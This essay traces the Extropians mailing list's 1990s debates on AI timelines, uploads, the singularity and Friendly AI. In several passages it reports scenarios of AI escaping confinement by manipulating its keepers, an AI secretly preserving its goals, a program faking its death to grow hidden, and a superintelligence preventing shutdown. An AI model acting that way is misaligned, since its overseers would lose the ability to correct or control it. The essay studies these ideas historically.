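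Bostrom argued that a utilitarian, who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, should put safety ahead of colonising space quickly. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses less than one per cent of the possible total, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

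The argument assumes that creating extra happy people is good in itself and that colonising other stars is possible. Many people reject or doubt these assumptions. Bostrom addressed the first by arguing that utilitarians who care only about people who exist anyway should accept a modified version of his conclusion. They have more reason to want the technology soon, because people alive now will miss the benefits if it comes too late, but they also have a strong reason not to let everyone die.

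According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from spreading into space late, but writers discussing extinction now usually use it for the loss if humanity never spreads at all.

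## What did they say about artificial intelligence?

Bostrom's 10³⁸ future minds would all run on computers. Throughout the 1990s, extropians had argued about how soon a computer could run even one such mind and what would happen next. Their main starting points were two texts from 1993, a forecast by Hans Moravec and a paper by Vernor Vinge.

### Moravec's timetable

By 1965 computers could prove theorems and solve calculus problems. But the programs that controlled robot arms in the early 1970s often took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec concluded that reasoning is much easier than seeing and moving. Sight and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, compared with perhaps 100,000 for abstract thought. He thought people underrate these older skills because every human and most animals have them.

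He therefore used eyesight to estimate the power of the brain. He reckoned that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to detect edges and motion as well as the human retina does, which was the speed of an average supercomputer in 1993. A whole brain would need about ten thousand times as much, or ten trillion a second. Computers had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected the hardware to match the brain in less than fifty years.

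Moravec turned this trend into a timetable for four generations of general-purpose robots, with their power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

| Period | Power (MIPS) | Comparable to | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Finding its way and handling everyday objects |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulating the world around it |
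| 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

The last figure looks like a slip. A thousandfold increase every twenty years is about thirtyfold per decade, which fits the first three rows but would put the fourth at around 30 million.

Each generation of robots would do for itself what factory supercomputers had done for the previous generation. A third-generation robot, for example, would practise a new task many times in simulation and then probably succeed at its first real attempt. If someone told a fourth-generation robot that the bath was running, it would foresee a flood and go to turn off the tap.

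The weak point in Moravec's argument is the step from hardware to ability, because someone can know how much computing a brain needs without knowing how to program a computer to do the same work. Graphics cards for computer games passed ten trillion simple operations a second in about 2017, well within his fifty years, but the adaptable robots he expected to "find jobs everywhere" by then did not exist.

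### Vinge's deadline

Vinge gave his paper in March 1993 at a symposium in Ohio sponsored by a NASA research centre. The proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), also include Moravec's "Pigs in Cyberspace" and a paper by Hall on utility fog. *Extropy* published Moravec and Hall on the same subjects at around the same time, so it was not the only outlet for such ideas.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from a computer, a large network "waking up", very close links between people and machines, or biology. He argued by analogy with evolution that change would then be extremely fast. Animals adapt only as quickly as natural selection works, while humans can try things out in their heads first, which is thousands of times faster. Machines that could run such simulations faster still would make the future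 as different from the human past as humans are from animals.

Vinge also asked whether anyone could control such a machine. Drexler had suggested confining it or building rules into it, but Vinge thought neither would work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have 114 years to plan for every hour that passed for the masters, and could sooner or later give them some "helpful advice" that led to escape. Vinge thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competitors would build machines without them. He thought a legal ban would fail for the same reason, since it would only ensure that somebody else built the machine first.

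Vinge hoped it would be safer to use computers to make people cleverer. For example, he suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. But after going through his own proposals, he was no longer sure they were safer. One of his reviewers had pointed out that enhanced individuals could become a sinister elite.

### "If Uploads Come First"

Vinge's list of routes left out uploading. In *If Uploads Come First*, an article in *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if uploading succeeded first. After nine years in AI research, he suspected that designing a mind from scratch was one of the hardest tasks people could attempt. Computers might be powerful enough long before anyone could write the software. But programmers can move a program to a new kind of machine without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Similarly,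 people might be able to copy a brain once they understood its cells.

Hanson's main argument was that copying uploads would drive down wages. Suppose a contract lawyer has been uploaded, and somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She might agree if the copy could earn enough for its life to be worth living. If lawyers' pay is well above that minimum, the copy could borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan from its earnings. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so copying stops only when pay has fallen to about the lowest wage that any such upload will accept. By then, a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of one person. Copies could also borrow to retrain, so wages would fall in other professions too.

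A few uploads willing to be copied would be enough for this, even if most people did not want copies of themselves, because only the willing ones would multiply. Hanson expected that minds that valued life even when it was hard or short would soon dominate the population.

Total wealth would still rise. People who owned shares or land could stop working and keep getting richer, while people who had only their labour to sell would lose. Hanson advised readers to spread their assets and look for ways to sell part of their future wages. He thought governments should tax uploads rather than ban them, though he admitted in a footnote that this would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. Delay could make inequality worse, because computers would be cheaper by the time uploading arrived, and the first few uploads could fill almost every kind of job before anyone else had a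 chance.

Hanson calculated that an upload could have a body seven millimetres tall and live about 260 times faster than a human. It would use 16 watts, so it would "glow like Tinkerbell in air".

The article is also evidence about the list's private years. Hanson thanked more than twenty people, including Finney, Szabo, May and Vinge, and said that many of the discussions behind the article had taken place on the Extropians list. He had also put an early argument about copied minds to the readers of sci.nanotech and asked them, "So where does it go wrong?"

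Subscribers were still arguing about the article years later. In December 1999 one quoted Hanson as seeing "very little chance" that typical copies would earn much more than subsistence, and suggested that one upload might do thousands of jobs at once. This could make that upload rich, but it would hardly help the thousands of workers it replaced. On 15 July 2000 Finney wrote that he was "still concerned about the quality of life of the uploads". Hanson had argued in the article that uploads would choose to have many poorer copies, much as parents choose the expense of children, but that is weak reassurance if competition favours whoever will accept the worst conditions.

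In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson applied the argument about wages to intelligent machines in general, not only to uploads. At first, computers do only a few jobs and make human workers more productive, so wages rise. Later they take over most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, made a similar case about AI that can do every human job. He used a standard formula for an economy's output:

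Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

Here L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals the output added by one more worker, which is

a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ

Since a is less than one, the wage falls as L grows. If a is two thirds, for example, a thousandfold increase in workers without more capital or better technology cuts the wage to a tenth of what it was.

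AI would also improve technology and build more capital, so Barnett thought wages might rise for years. But technology cannot improve forever, and land and energy are limited. He put the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Like Hanson, he noted people could live well on other income.

Hanson's assumption that uploads would come first now looks wrong. AI programs can draft contracts, and nobody has uploaded a lawyer.

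### The debate of September 1998

A debate about Vinge's singularity is the best surviving example of how the forum handled a big idea. Hanson organised it because conversations on the subject kept drifting off topic. He reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge answered each of them, and then anyone could join in on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Minsky, Moravec, Drexler and I. J. Good were invited but did not comment. Those who did were mostly regulars from the list, along with the science fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin.

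The first dispute was over Vinge's claim that life after the singularity would be "unknowable", because posthumans would be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly. Humans can, so we should be able to follow at least an explanation of how a cleverer mind works. Finney pointed out that even insects predict people well enough for their own purposes, such as butterflies that avoid us and lice that live off us. Bostrom added that if we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it go well.

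Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" and settled for the milder claim that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He could imagine a superhuman with extraordinarily good intuition but a conscious mind no deeper than a person's. He still leaned intuitively towards the stronger claim.

In *Singularity*, posted on 7 September, Hanson (1998) accepted the milder wording and turned to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become unrecognisable over a billion years, but that Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years without brains getting faster, and had hardly sped up over the past century even though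 computers had become vastly faster.

In his earlier comment he had also explained why cleverer minds might not lead to an explosion. People make the easiest improvements first, so each further one is harder. Average IQ scores had risen for a century, but at a steady rate. Engineers' design tools had kept improving, yet Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had not accelerated. He argued that a one-off increase in thinking speed would make the economy larger but would not make it grow faster afterwards.

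Finney replied to Hanson that computer simulations would be faster, larger and more detailed than anything a human mind could manage. He also suggested that computers might speed up progress only once they passed a threshold. They had not sped it up so far because they still did very little of the world's thinking, but within a few decades their total power could exceed that of all human brains. He warned of "social shear", with some people racing ahead while others held back.

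Hanson, the sceptic, answered the same evening that even if Finney was right, the economy might double only every two years, which might be too slow for Vinge. But this would be growth of about 41 per cent a year, more than ten times the world economy's usual rate, and most economists would have called it a revolution.

Hanson's first objection was weak because it showed only that progress can accelerate without faster processors, not that faster processors make no difference. His second was better, though Finney's threshold could explain it. Neither Finney nor Vinge could say where the threshold was, or why crossing it would transform the world in months rather than decades. Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that the change would be fast, and Hanson was right to ask for more than an analogy.

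Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Vinge had remarked in 1993 that a dog's mind would not gain human insight just by running faster, and More thought that the same limit applied to people. A very fast human-level mind would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower organisations. Companies had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved. Vinge still expected a very fast transition but agreed that a slow one would be "ever so much safer". More's argument is convincing for factories and medicine but much less so for software, where a machine can test an improvement without waiting for anyone to build anything.

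On 18 September Hanson turned to an argument of Yudkowsky's, which he called the closest he had seen to a coherent case for explosive growth. Suppose computers as intelligent as humans take two years to double the speed of computers. The faster machines can do the next two years' work in one, and the doubling after that takes six months. The total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

after which speed is infinite. Hanson objected that if the number of researchers working on computer hardware doubled next year, nobody would expect the doubling time to halve. Another subscriber, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that engineers were already using each generation of chips to design the next, and that the result was steady exponential growth.

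Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the sum only as an illustration of positive feedback. He then gave a more personal reason for expecting a singularity: "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He thought he would need five years, given as much computing power as a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him.

The debate ended in some frustration. On 16 September Hanson forwarded a message in which Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence looked achievable fairly soon, and the progress that followed would be harder to understand than past progress. Vinge still thought a very sudden takeoff was the most likely outcome. The second most likely, he thought, was no singularity at all, because software would become too complex to manage. Hanson answered "O.K. Uncle" and complained that Vinge would not defend his dramatic views on timing. Yudkowsky thought the focus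 on Vinge was a mistake, because Vinge had merely "noticed" the singularity. He later posted a mock-biblical summary in which each participant saw the singularity through the prejudices of his own profession.

The debate led an originator to defend his idea in public and accept a weaker version of it, which is more than many academic exchanges achieve. It did much less to settle the question of speed. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about that again on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, and their collected arguments fill a book of more than 700 pages. In a later article for general readers, Hanson predicted a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, though he thought the published wording was a bit too bold. His last draft had said only that there might be a change just as dramatic.

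### From speed to goals

The public programmes of the Extro conferences show how the main question about AI changed. In 1997, a panel called "Continuity or Singularity?" discussed how fast AI would arrive. The panellists were Minsky, Carl Feynman, Hanson, Merkle and the entrepreneur Peter Voss, according to the Extropy Institute. In 2001, a panel discussed how to ensure that a superintelligence would be friendly.

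Several people in the 1998 debate discussed what a superintelligence would want. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, doubted that it would want power, since great intelligence does not always bring ambition. He gave the example of Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Vinge agreed that the cleverest machines might prefer to live somewhere else, perhaps on a neutron star, but worried that "second and third rate superhumans" would stay behind. He most feared an arms race between two states that both believed the first to build a superintelligence would win for good. Each might take enormous risks in the final hours of the race.

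Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would not adopt worthier goals just because it was clever. He saw nothing implausible about one that wanted only to turn the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build it. He expected a superintelligence to have its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake, so he thought people could partly predict the future by working out who would build the first one and what its builders would want.

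Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view. In his comment for the same debate, he warned readers that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity". If it came to "Us or Them", he wrote, "I'm with Them". He had T-shirts that said "Singularity 2005", which he described as a target date. He reasoned that he could not work out the ultimate good, so the best plan was to create minds that could. If those minds exterminated humanity, he thought, they would have reasons that humans would accept if humans were clever enough to understand them.

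He thought it a "hideously bad idea" to give an AI arbitrary goals. If people programmed it to serve humans, it might come to interpret "humans" as robots or "serve" as exterminate. This was a sensible worry, but his alternative depended on moral truths existing and on a superintelligence discovering them and acting on them. He admitted that if morality was not like that, he "could be suicidally wrong".

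Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* set out the technologies, money and organisation needed to reach the Singularity. Much of the plan became obsolete after July 2000, when he and others founded the Singularity Institute to build an AI for that purpose.

By that autumn he was defending a different position in a thread called "Why would AI want to be friendly?" Finney argued that an AI would start as a coding aid, then become something like a very dumb human, and only much later a superintelligence. In the early stages people would have to direct it because, like existing programs, it could not choose its own goals. On 5 September 2000 Yudkowsky answered "Yes", provided that none of the stages went by too fast.

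Other subscribers were harder to satisfy. Yudkowsky had imagined a powerful AI, the "Sysop", that would settle conflicts between other minds. Samantha Atkins objected that it would have to do so without ever having experienced what it was like to be one of us. On 14 September Yudkowsky wrote that he had "been convinced of one thing", that he needed to write a web page specifically about "Friendly AI". Ten days later he complained that nobody bothered to distinguish subgoals from supergoals. A supergoal is a system's ultimate goal, and subgoals are the steps towards it. An AI might seek more computing power only as a means of helping people.

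Eugene Leitl, a subscriber in Munich, replied on 1 October to the claim that greater power would make an AI more efficiently friendly. He wrote that it could equally make the AI more efficiently hostile, since a "totally impotent devil is not much of a devil". He also asked Yudkowsky to stop using the word "Friendly", because it meant different things to different people. The second objection was the deeper one, because a design for pursuing a goal reliably is of little use until somebody has decided what the goal should be.

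Yudkowsky reported that Goertzel expected an AI to become more intelligent slowly, within a human economy, much as More had argued in 1998. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that the change would be very fast, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign for that scenario". The case for overdesigning was a better argument than any prediction about speed, because precautions designed for a fast takeoff would probably also help in a slow one.

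In *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky posed some design problems to the list. In one, the programmers make such a bad mistake that the AI tries to keep its original goals and realises it must do so "surreptitiously". He asked how anyone could detect this, and ruled out "ad-hoc patches" because nobody could think of every patch in advance. AI safety researchers still work on versions of this problem.

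In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the list on 18 April that the first version of a web page that had taken him eight months was ready for comment. He said it was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper it belonged to. The finished document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), is dated 15 June, the day Extro 5 opened. It treats benevolence as something engineers have to design, and looks at how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's. At the conference, Yudkowsky joined Sandberg, Michael Korns and John Smart on the panel "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence".

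In less than three years he had gone from trusting a superintelligence to find the right goals to arguing that people had to design them. He was already defending Friendly AI when critics on the list persuaded him to write about it, so the surviving posts show that they pushed him to explain his new view, not that they caused him to adopt it.

### What they did not expect

The extropians expected intelligent machines, but very few of them expected anything like a large language model, a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. They knew about neural networks, and *Extropy* had published a seven-part introduction to them. In 1998 Bostrom guessed that, with powerful enough hardware, methods such as neural networks might produce human-level intelligence within a few years. But the extropians mostly didn't foresee how much a fairly general learning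 program could pick up from data that people had never prepared for it.

Moravec had put learning at the centre of his forecast for robots, but he thought they would probably get language from a hand-built database of common sense like that of Cyc, a long-running project to write down everyday knowledge for computers. He also expected robots that could clean a kitchen to come before programs that could hold a conversation, but the programs reached the public first. That order fits his timetable less well than it fits his own observation that seeing and moving are harder than reasoning.

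Alexander Chislenko warned in the 1998 debate that if people could model a small insect's intelligence, a million times more memory and speed would only give them "a lot of very fast insects". He thought qualitative progress would need better methods of design. Researchers did find better methods, but much of the later progress came from giving similar networks more data and computing power, which is roughly what he had said would not work.

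Hanson argued on the list that progress in AI depended on "lots of little insights" that took years of reading and experience to accumulate, while Yudkowsky was hoping for a few big breakthroughs. Hanson came closer in one respect, since language models do absorb a vast number of small facts and patterns. But they do so by processing text far faster than any person can read. Another subscriber, John Clark, had raised that possibility against Hanson, asking what would happen if the rate of discovery "increases astronomically".

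Vinge may have made the best guess about how AI would be developed. He suggested that software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that large systems would keep failing and there would be no singularity. He told readers to watch how programmers built their most powerful systems. He would bet against a singularity if they kept engineering them step by step, but thought one was probably coming if they turned to unpredictable, "biological" methods. In that case, people might describe the best systems in animal terms in ten or fifteen years. He thought people would accept the unpredictability, as they had once trusted their lives to dogs and horses. Neural networks began to take over much of AI research in 2012, fourteen years after he wrote.

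The extropians also had little to say about who would build these systems. Yudkowsky planned for a private research team to design the AI, and told Atkins that the project should cost little compared with other major undertakings. Vinge worried about governments. Both expected competition, but neither described commercial laboratories that would spend billions of dollars on computing and sell access to each new model while working on the next. More had at least expected superintelligence to develop within the ordinary economy, among corporations and their customers.

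### The reunion of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI online. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) says the debate felt like a revival of the old list, with the same people discussing the same issues. Its writer says he belongs to the transhumanist camp, so he may have been readier to see the strengths of Yudkowsky's opponents.

Yudkowsky had almost reversed his 1998 position. He argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies. He now regarded Friendly AI as a failed project, because language models are "black boxes" whose inner workings nobody can properly inspect. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke its rules. He would count it a success if humanity survived, even if that meant a conventional war.

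Max More stressed the danger of not building advanced AI. He said that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that AI could help. This was the old extropian priority, and it made delay seem far worse to him than to someone thinking mainly about future generations. Others at the debate wanted several layers of imperfect safeguards, or a "technological immune system", an idea familiar to anyone who had followed the gray goo thread in 1997. Some hoped that language models would help people build a more transparent kind of AI.

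The two sides disagreed about whether people could recover from a serious failure. Layers of safeguards work well if failures are small enough for people to notice and repair. Yudkowsky sees no value in them because he thinks no one will recover from the first serious failure, much as he thought about gray goo in 1997. He has changed his mind about whether a superintelligence would be good for people, but his view of how quickly it would overpower them has changed much less.

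They also discussed who invented the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Bostrom made the example famous, but Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said that he might have thought of it first. Bostrom had made the same point in 1998 with an example about park benches, and he published it where Sandberg and Yudkowsky were both taking part. Any of the three could have come up with the paperclip version after that.

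## Was this forum ahead of the universities, and was it right?

Nobody can say who first thought of the paperclip maximiser, or of much else that the extropians discussed. Even so, later writers have made large claims for their list. Evans (2023), in *Extropia's Children Redux*, traces cryptocurrencies, modern thinking about AI, effective altruism (the movement to do the most good possible) and the online "rationalist" movement back to this obscure list. Axios (2025), a pseudonymous blogger, goes about as far in *The Future Is Extropian*, calling the list a "distributed research environment" where cryptographers, economists and philosophers tested one another's ideas. An interviewer in The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* also thought that many of the tech industry's intellectual pursuits went back to the Extropians.

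Max More agrees, writing in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter that in the early 1990s the list discussed many ideas that people now consider prophetic. He added that Finney and several other extropians created Bitcoin, but nobody has proved this.

Bostrom made a more modest claim in 2005. He wrote that the quality of posts had varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best conversations were in some ways "far advanced" over anything in print. He was describing several email lists, including the Extropians', and meant discussion of the consequences of future technologies rather than how to build them. He gave no examples, so his judgement is hard to check.

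More, Bostrom, Finney and Prisco all took part in the discussions they praise. Later writers depend on the participants' memories and on an archive that lacks the first five years. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, did at least read the surviving posts, and was "constantly surprised" by how much of the modern debate about AI and extinction they had covered in 1996. This is good evidence that the list anticipated today's debate, but showing that it was ahead of the universities would require comparing the posts with what was already in print.

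### Who had the ideas first

Other people had stated most of the main arguments about dangerous AI before the list began in 1991. Samuel Butler warned in 1863 that machines would replace humans as the dominant beings on Earth, and he recommended giving machines up, much as Bill Joy did in 2000. John von Neumann argued in a 1948 lecture that machines below a certain level of complexity can only build simpler ones, but that machines above it could build ones more complex than themselves. In 1951 Alan Turing expected that learning machines would soon outstrip people and eventually take control. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1959, six years before the article people usually cite for it.

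The harder questions, about a machine's goals, were already in print too. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots have orders "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They interfere in everything people do and lobotomise anyone who resists. The philosopher Laszlo Versenyi argued in 1974 that to make a robot safe, its builders would need to know all human purposes exactly, including those that would matter only in situations nobody had met yet. They could avoid this by making the robot just like a person, but then it would be much less useful. Yudkowsky ran into the same difficulty when he tried to design Friendly AI.

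Good had also anticipated some of Yudkowsky's positions. In 1970 he warned that people might not be able to stop a superintelligence by switching off the power, because it would outwit them, so they had to think about its motives. In 1982 he suggested that people might have to build the machine first and then ask it about ethics, which is close to what Yudkowsky wanted in 1998. An AI that hides its real goals had already appeared in Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), where a program spreads through computer networks and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

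In 1966, a writer named Cade described an arms race between governments with superhuman computers. A government that limited what its computer could know would get worse decisions from it, while one that set no limits would in effect hand the country over to it. Cade thought competition would force governments to set no limits, and that this would end in a single world dictatorship. Vinge and Bostrom feared similar races thirty years later.

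The extropians acknowledged that they built on earlier work. According to *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, ten published books covered the basics of their thought "pretty well". They included Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* and Moravec's *Mind Children*, which Harvard University Press published in 1988. Moravec (1989) adapted *Mind Children* into an article, *After Life*, two years before the list began. While the list was still private, Minsky (1994) published *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* in *Scientific American*, which had far more readers than *Extropy*, and wrote that people would eventually use nanotechnology to replace their brains entirely.

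The forum does seem to have been first with some narrower ideas, such as Hanson's economics of copied workers and Bradbury's nested computers. Reboil's contents list for *Extropy* has two more good candidates. Issue 16 carried Szabo's article on "smart contracts", agreements that software carries out automatically, about twenty years before programmers made them a large part of the cryptocurrency business. In issue 12, from about 1993, Hanson, Finney, Szabo, Drexler and Dinkelacker debated "nanarchy", or automated systems of policing and defence, years before the gray goo thread and Yudkowsky's Sysop. In the best of these cases, someone with training in economics or computer science applied it to a technology that most of their profession ignored.

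### What the philosophers had already done

Academic philosophers were well ahead of the extropians on some questions. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that records every cell in a traveller's body, destroys the body and builds a replica on Mars. In a second version, the original stays alive, so two people have an equal claim to be the traveller. Anyone who wonders whether they would survive being uploaded faces the same problem. Parfit concluded that survival in the strict sense matters less than people think, and that continuity of memories, character and intentions is what counts.

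Personal identity was a normal subject for a philosophy department. Max More wrote his doctoral thesis on it while he was running the Extropy Institute, so the universities and the forum were not entirely separate.

Parfit had also made the moral argument at the centre of Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and might last far longer. Bostrom added the planet-sized computers, the number of lives they could support, and the comparison between delay and safety.

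Parfit's work also bears on Hanson's prediction that typical uploads would earn just enough to make life worth living. Parfit had argued ten years earlier that if we simply add up wellbeing, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living counts as better than a smaller one whose members all live very well. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion and spent years trying to avoid it. Hanson gave an economic reason to think that such a world might come about.

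In 1996, the year the list's public archive begins, the Canadian philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World*, an academic book on human extinction. He surveyed threats from nuclear war and disease to nanotechnology and intelligent machines, and put the chance of extinction within five centuries at about 30 per cent. He also defended the "doomsday argument", which came from Brandon Carter, the physicist who developed the mathematics used in the Great Filter argument.

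The doomsday argument treats each of us as a random pick from all the humans who will ever live. Suppose about 100 billion people have been born, and the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A random person is a thousand times more likely to have our place in the order of births if the total is 200 billion. Someone who first gave early extinction a one per cent chance should then raise that to about 91 per cent. Many philosophers reject the assumption that we are random picks but have struggled to agree on what is wrong with it.

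Bostrom names Parfit as a forerunner, along with Jonathan Glover, whose *What Sort of People Should There Be?* (1984) dealt with genetic engineering and with technologies that would make people's lives more open to others. Bostrom calls Glover's treatment "well ahead of its time", praise much like what he gives the email lists. The lists were probably ahead of print on the economics and strategy of new technologies, but they were not ahead on ethics.

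### A place to keep arguing

A more defensible claim is that the Extropians list was the first place where people discussed these subjects continuously. Good had proposed an association in 1970 to study the implications of superintelligent machines, but little seems to have come of it. The people who wrote about dangerous AI before 1991 were scattered over more than a century, and many of them were novelists. Subscribers to the list could put an argument to people who had already thought about the subject, and often got an answer the same day.

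The strength of this claim depends on the subject.

| Subject | In print before 1991 | Other regular forum in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers of superintelligence | Butler, Turing, Good | None that was well known |
| Nanotechnology | Drexler | Foresight conferences, sci.nanotech |
| Space settlement | O'Neill, Tipler | Space Studies Institute conferences |
| Whether a copy is the same person | Parfit, Moravec | Philosophy journals and seminars |

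The list has a good claim on the dangers of AI and a poor one on the other three. Even on AI, "continuously" is too strong, because discussion on the list almost stopped between 1994 and 1996. The public record of sustained argument about what an AI would want also dates from the second half of the decade.

The extropians were not the first to join these subjects together, though some admirers say they were. Bostrom notes that J. D. Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) had already combined space colonisation with bionic implants and better minds. *Engines of Creation* had chapters on AI, space, medicine, cryonics and weapons, all in one argument about molecular machines.

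But Bernal and Drexler had each made these connections alone, and an author working alone can easily get one wrong. On the list, people from different fields could check such connections. Carl Feynman used what he knew about the stiffness of materials to attack Bostrom's theory of the first nanopower, and Hanson used economics to argue against Vinge. At a university in the 1990s, these people would have worked in separate departments and had little reason to read one another. This checking across fields is the best argument for the forum, and it fits Bostrom's judgement fairly well.

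### Seven forecasts from 1995

In 1995, under the heading "Future Forecasts", *Extropy* published predictions by Drexler, Szabo, More, Mark Miller, FM-2030, Gregory Benford and Stephen Bridge, then president of Alcor. Tabarrok, who revisited the predictions in 2023, mentions two of the developments they tried to predict the dates of, indefinite biological lifespans and machines that eat asteroids and reproduce.

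Neither exists in December 2026, so anyone who predicted an earlier date was wrong. American life expectancy rose from about 76 years in 1995 to about 79 in 2024, a useful gain but far from an end to ageing. The largest sample a spacecraft has brought back from an asteroid weighs about 120 grams, and no machine can build a copy of itself from asteroid rock.

None of the seven researched ageing, although Walford, the gerontologist in the same issue, did. FM-2030 chose his name because he would turn 100 in 2030 and expected people to have stopped ageing by then. He died of cancer in 2000, and Alcor preserved his body.

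In a 1993 *Wired* forecast, included in Elon University's collection of predictions, Drexler also expected electronics to shrink to the size of molecules around 2015, when "a million modern supercomputers could fit in your pocket". In 2015 the smallest parts of a transistor were still dozens of atoms wide. Moravec estimated that an average supercomputer in 1993 did a billion calculations a second, so a million of them would do a thousand trillion. One of the best phones of 2023 did about 35 trillion very simple operations a second. That equals 35,000 of the 1993 supercomputers, which would have astonished most people at the time, but it was still short of Drexler's forecast for 2015 by a factor of almost 30.

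The extropians did much better on AI. In June 1999 one subscriber, answering a question from *Wired*, predicted that desktop computers would match the human brain around 2020 to 2025, and that people could then expect "conversational, intelligent" computer companions and employees. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Most such programs run in data centres rather than on desktop computers, but the forecast was still excellent. The same subscriber also had hopes for two new rocket companies, Rotary Rocket and Pioneer Rocketplane, but neither reached space.

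Vinge's predicted range for superhuman intelligence, 2005 to 2030, has held up better than most people would have guessed even ten years ago. In October 1997 Finney complained, in a message that Michael Lorrey quoted, that the singularity always "stays about 20-30 years in the future". He wanted evidence that anyone in 1980 had put it as late as 2035. Yudkowsky answered from memory that in about 1980, or possibly 1984, Moravec had first calculated that human-equivalent AI would arrive in 2035.

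The habit Finney noticed was real. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted one another and that the most popular answer was 15 to 25 years away. But many forecasters now give dates only a few years away, so their predictions have moved closer to Vinge's original deadline.

The expected order of events has also changed. At Extro 3, Merkle proposed nanotechnology as the way to advance AI. Clark, in *The A.I. Futures Project*, passes on more recent forecasts to Extropolis, a discussion group. AI would beat the best humans at everything that doesn't require a body by November 2027, and would cure ageing and upload a human brain in late 2028. Drexler's self-copying machines would not arrive until December 2035, so AI might eventually provide nanotechnology instead of depending on it. The dates for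 ageing and uploading look very optimistic, because these technologies have to be tested on living bodies and brains.

Kurzweil, the keynote speaker at Extro 5, is an example of how much a forecaster's score depends on the grading. Dan Luu, who graded several well-known futurists, gave him 7 per cent. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, another attempt at grading, was more favourable, and thought Kurzweil had expected too much change in hardware and biology but had generally been much better on software. Speech recognition and live captions, for example, did arrive, though years late. The extropians' mistakes follow the same pattern. Their forecasts were most accurate about things programmers could test on a computer, and least accurate about things that required building machines or waiting for people to age.

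In Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco, an insider who had been rereading the old archives, says he used to find the extropians' timelines unrealistically optimistic, but recent progress in AI has made him far more hopeful. He may be right about AI, but it is less clear that success there makes the old dates for everything else more credible.

### Keeping score

Some subscribers worried at the time that nobody was checking the predictions. In December 1996 Gregory Sullivan, in *PREDICTION*, warned the list about naive extrapolation. He recommended an old article by a writer named Stine to anyone who liked to put dates on the singularity. The article had a drawing of a couple dining in a Moon colony, with a view of a swimming pool, a zoo and a golf area. Stine had given no year for the colony, which Sullivan called a "good move".

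Randy Smith, another subscriber, wanted to collect all the list's failed predictions. He had tried once but found the archive's search tool inadequate, so he asked for volunteers. Burch answered in March 2001 and mentioned some predictions of his own from three years earlier. It is hard to judge how often the list was right without counting the ideas that failed, because admirers who search its 130,000 messages for ideas that later became important will find plenty.

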